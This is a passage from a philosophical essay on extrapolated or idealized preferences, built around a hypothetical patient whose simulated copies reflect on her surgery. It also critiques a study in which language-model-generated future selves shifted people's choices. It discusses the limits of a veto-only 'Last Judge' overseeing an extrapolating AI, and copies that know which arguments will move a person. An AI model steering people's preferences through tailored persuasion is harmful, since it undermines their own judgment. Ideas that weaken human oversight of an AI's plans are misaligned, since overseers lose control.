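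Each copy can honestly say that it is what Ann would become if she thought it over. Doctors who hear from only one copy will take its answer for her considered will, even though whoever arranged the reading list has in effect decided about the surgery. In this example, Ann has no considered will about the operation for a copy to report, only two possible ones.

Smith hoped that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires. If he is right, the two Anns disagree because at least one of them is still making a mistake, perhaps by giving too little weight to whatever it reads second. That is plausible, since a bias towards one's first opinion looks like a fault. But correcting it requires a rule about how much weight each memoir deserves, and Carlsmith argues that no fact settles this for a person who hasn't settled it herself. If a copy always gave most weight to the latest thing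 it had read, its conclusions would still depend on the order of reading.

Some defenders of extrapolation would put many copies into a kind of parliament to vote and bargain. This would be fairer than listening to one copy, but someone would have to choose the members and the voting rules. If 70% of the copies began with the speech memoirs, surgery would win with 70% of the vote.

Carlsmith also gives the best reason not to worry too much, which is that possible selves who differ about a great deal may still agree on some things. Hardly any version of him, for example, would want to spend his life eating bricks. If 990 of a thousand Anns who had read very different things all advised against the operation, her doctors would have learned something important about her. If the vote were 520 to 480, they should report the split rather than treat the majority's view as Ann's.

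### Meeting yourself in thirty years

The copies discussed so far have been imaginary, and they reflected without talking to Ann. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people talk to simulated versions of themselves who claim to have lived with a decision.

The participants were 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who each described a real decision they were unsure about, with two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. They said which option they were leaning towards, answered questions about their lives and hopes, and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. Software aged the face by thirty years and cloned the voice. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated fictional memories of the thirty years after the choice and used them to answer the participant's questions. The conversations lasted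 at least seven minutes.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group talked to a future self who had chosen option A, another to one who had chosen option B, and another to both. A fourth group talked to both and to a third self, who had taken a path the software had generated (option C), such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

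| Outcome | With future selves | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to A after meeting only the A self | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Moved to B after meeting only the B self | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Switched between A and B after meeting both | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Chose C after meeting all three | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The abstract says that a single future self "significantly" increased movement towards its own option. The results don't really support this, since the reported p-values were 0.068 and 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The first comparison is 7 of 38 people against 3 of 37. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers say they used, gives a p-value of about 0.17 for this, even in its more lenient one-sided form. The effects of meeting two or three selves were stronger but also rest on small numbers. For example, eight people chose the software's new option, while one person in the control group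 chose something other than A or B.

These future selves also weren't copies that had reflected. The software wrote their memories so that every choice turned out well, and the participants reported only what they intended to do. The study therefore doesn't show whether any future self was right about the person, but it is better evidence that hearing from one can change what a person says they want.

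The switches look more like persuasion than discovery. Chance decided which future self a participant in the first two groups met, and people seemed to move towards whichever one it was, though the results are weak. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who switched had weaker intentions afterwards to follow through on their choice, so they may not have thought the new preference through. Some may still have discovered what they had wanted all along, as somebody who had never thought of teaching might on hearing about it.

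They recommend showing people several future selves by default, to avoid pushing them in one direction. This is sensible, but about a third of the people shown both sides still switched their choice, three times as many as in the control group.

A hospital should therefore ask Ann what she wants and record her answer before she hears from any copy. If her first answer comes afterwards, nobody will be able to tell whether the copy reported wishes she already had or led her to adopt them.

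### Letting Ann have the last word

The obvious reply is that the copy should only advise. It would think for ten years and then explain its verdict to Ann, who could accept or reject it. If she accepts, the decision is hers, whatever we think of ideal advisers. If she rejects it, the doctors leave her alone.

When Ann is awake and competent, this is the right arrangement. It works especially well for verdicts close to what she already thinks. If the copy says, "You are afraid of a 20% risk, but the new study found 2%," she can read the study herself. If she changes her mind because of the study, she has given ordinary informed consent, even though the advice came from a copy.

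Her acceptance is weaker evidence that the copy found her considered will. The copy knows which arguments move her and has had ten years to prepare them. If the two Anns each had an hour alone with her, she might accept the verdict of whichever spoke first. To use invented numbers, if she would accept a correct verdict 90% of the time and a mistaken one 60% of the time because the copy knows her so well, her acceptance would favour the verdict being correct by a Bayes factor of only 1.5.

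The copy's own approval of its reflection is worth even less. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. After reading it, he would say it had opened his eyes. Almost any process that changes people's values, including brainwashing, can leave them glad of the change.

Sometimes Ann can't ratify the verdict. On Friday she is unconscious, and if the scan destroyed her brain, there is nobody left to ask. She may also be awake but unable to understand the verdict. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that reflect light. This version admits he can't explain why, but says that it is a bit like happiness and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can take the advice on trust or refuse it, but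 he can't judge it.

The galaxy-sized self could offer to enlarge Carlsmith's brain until he understood. But the person who then approved the verdict would be another product of the process he was supposed to check. The same would be true of Ann if she needed ten years with the copy's reading list to follow its reasons, and the order in which she read it could affect what she concluded.

In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at what the AI was about to do and whose only power would be to veto it. A veto could stop something obviously horrible. But a judge who saw something strange and magnificent would have to guess whether it was a mistake, and most of the people whose wishes the AI had extrapolated would never have been asked.

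Carlsmith concludes that his possible selves are advisers he can choose to follow, and that none of them has authority over him until he does. This view fits consent well. Ann may decide to trust a copy that has reflected for a weekend more than one that has reflected for a century, simply because she can still recognise herself in the first.

She could make that choice on Sunday, while she is able to, by approving the process in advance. In her document, she might give fifty copies a month each to reflect, with different reading lists, and tell the doctors to go ahead only if at least forty-five agree. The copies would then act as her delegates, and their verdict would have her authority even though she never heard it. She would be taking a risk on people she might become. She would also need to name someone to decide if the copies were divided, and might well choose her sister.
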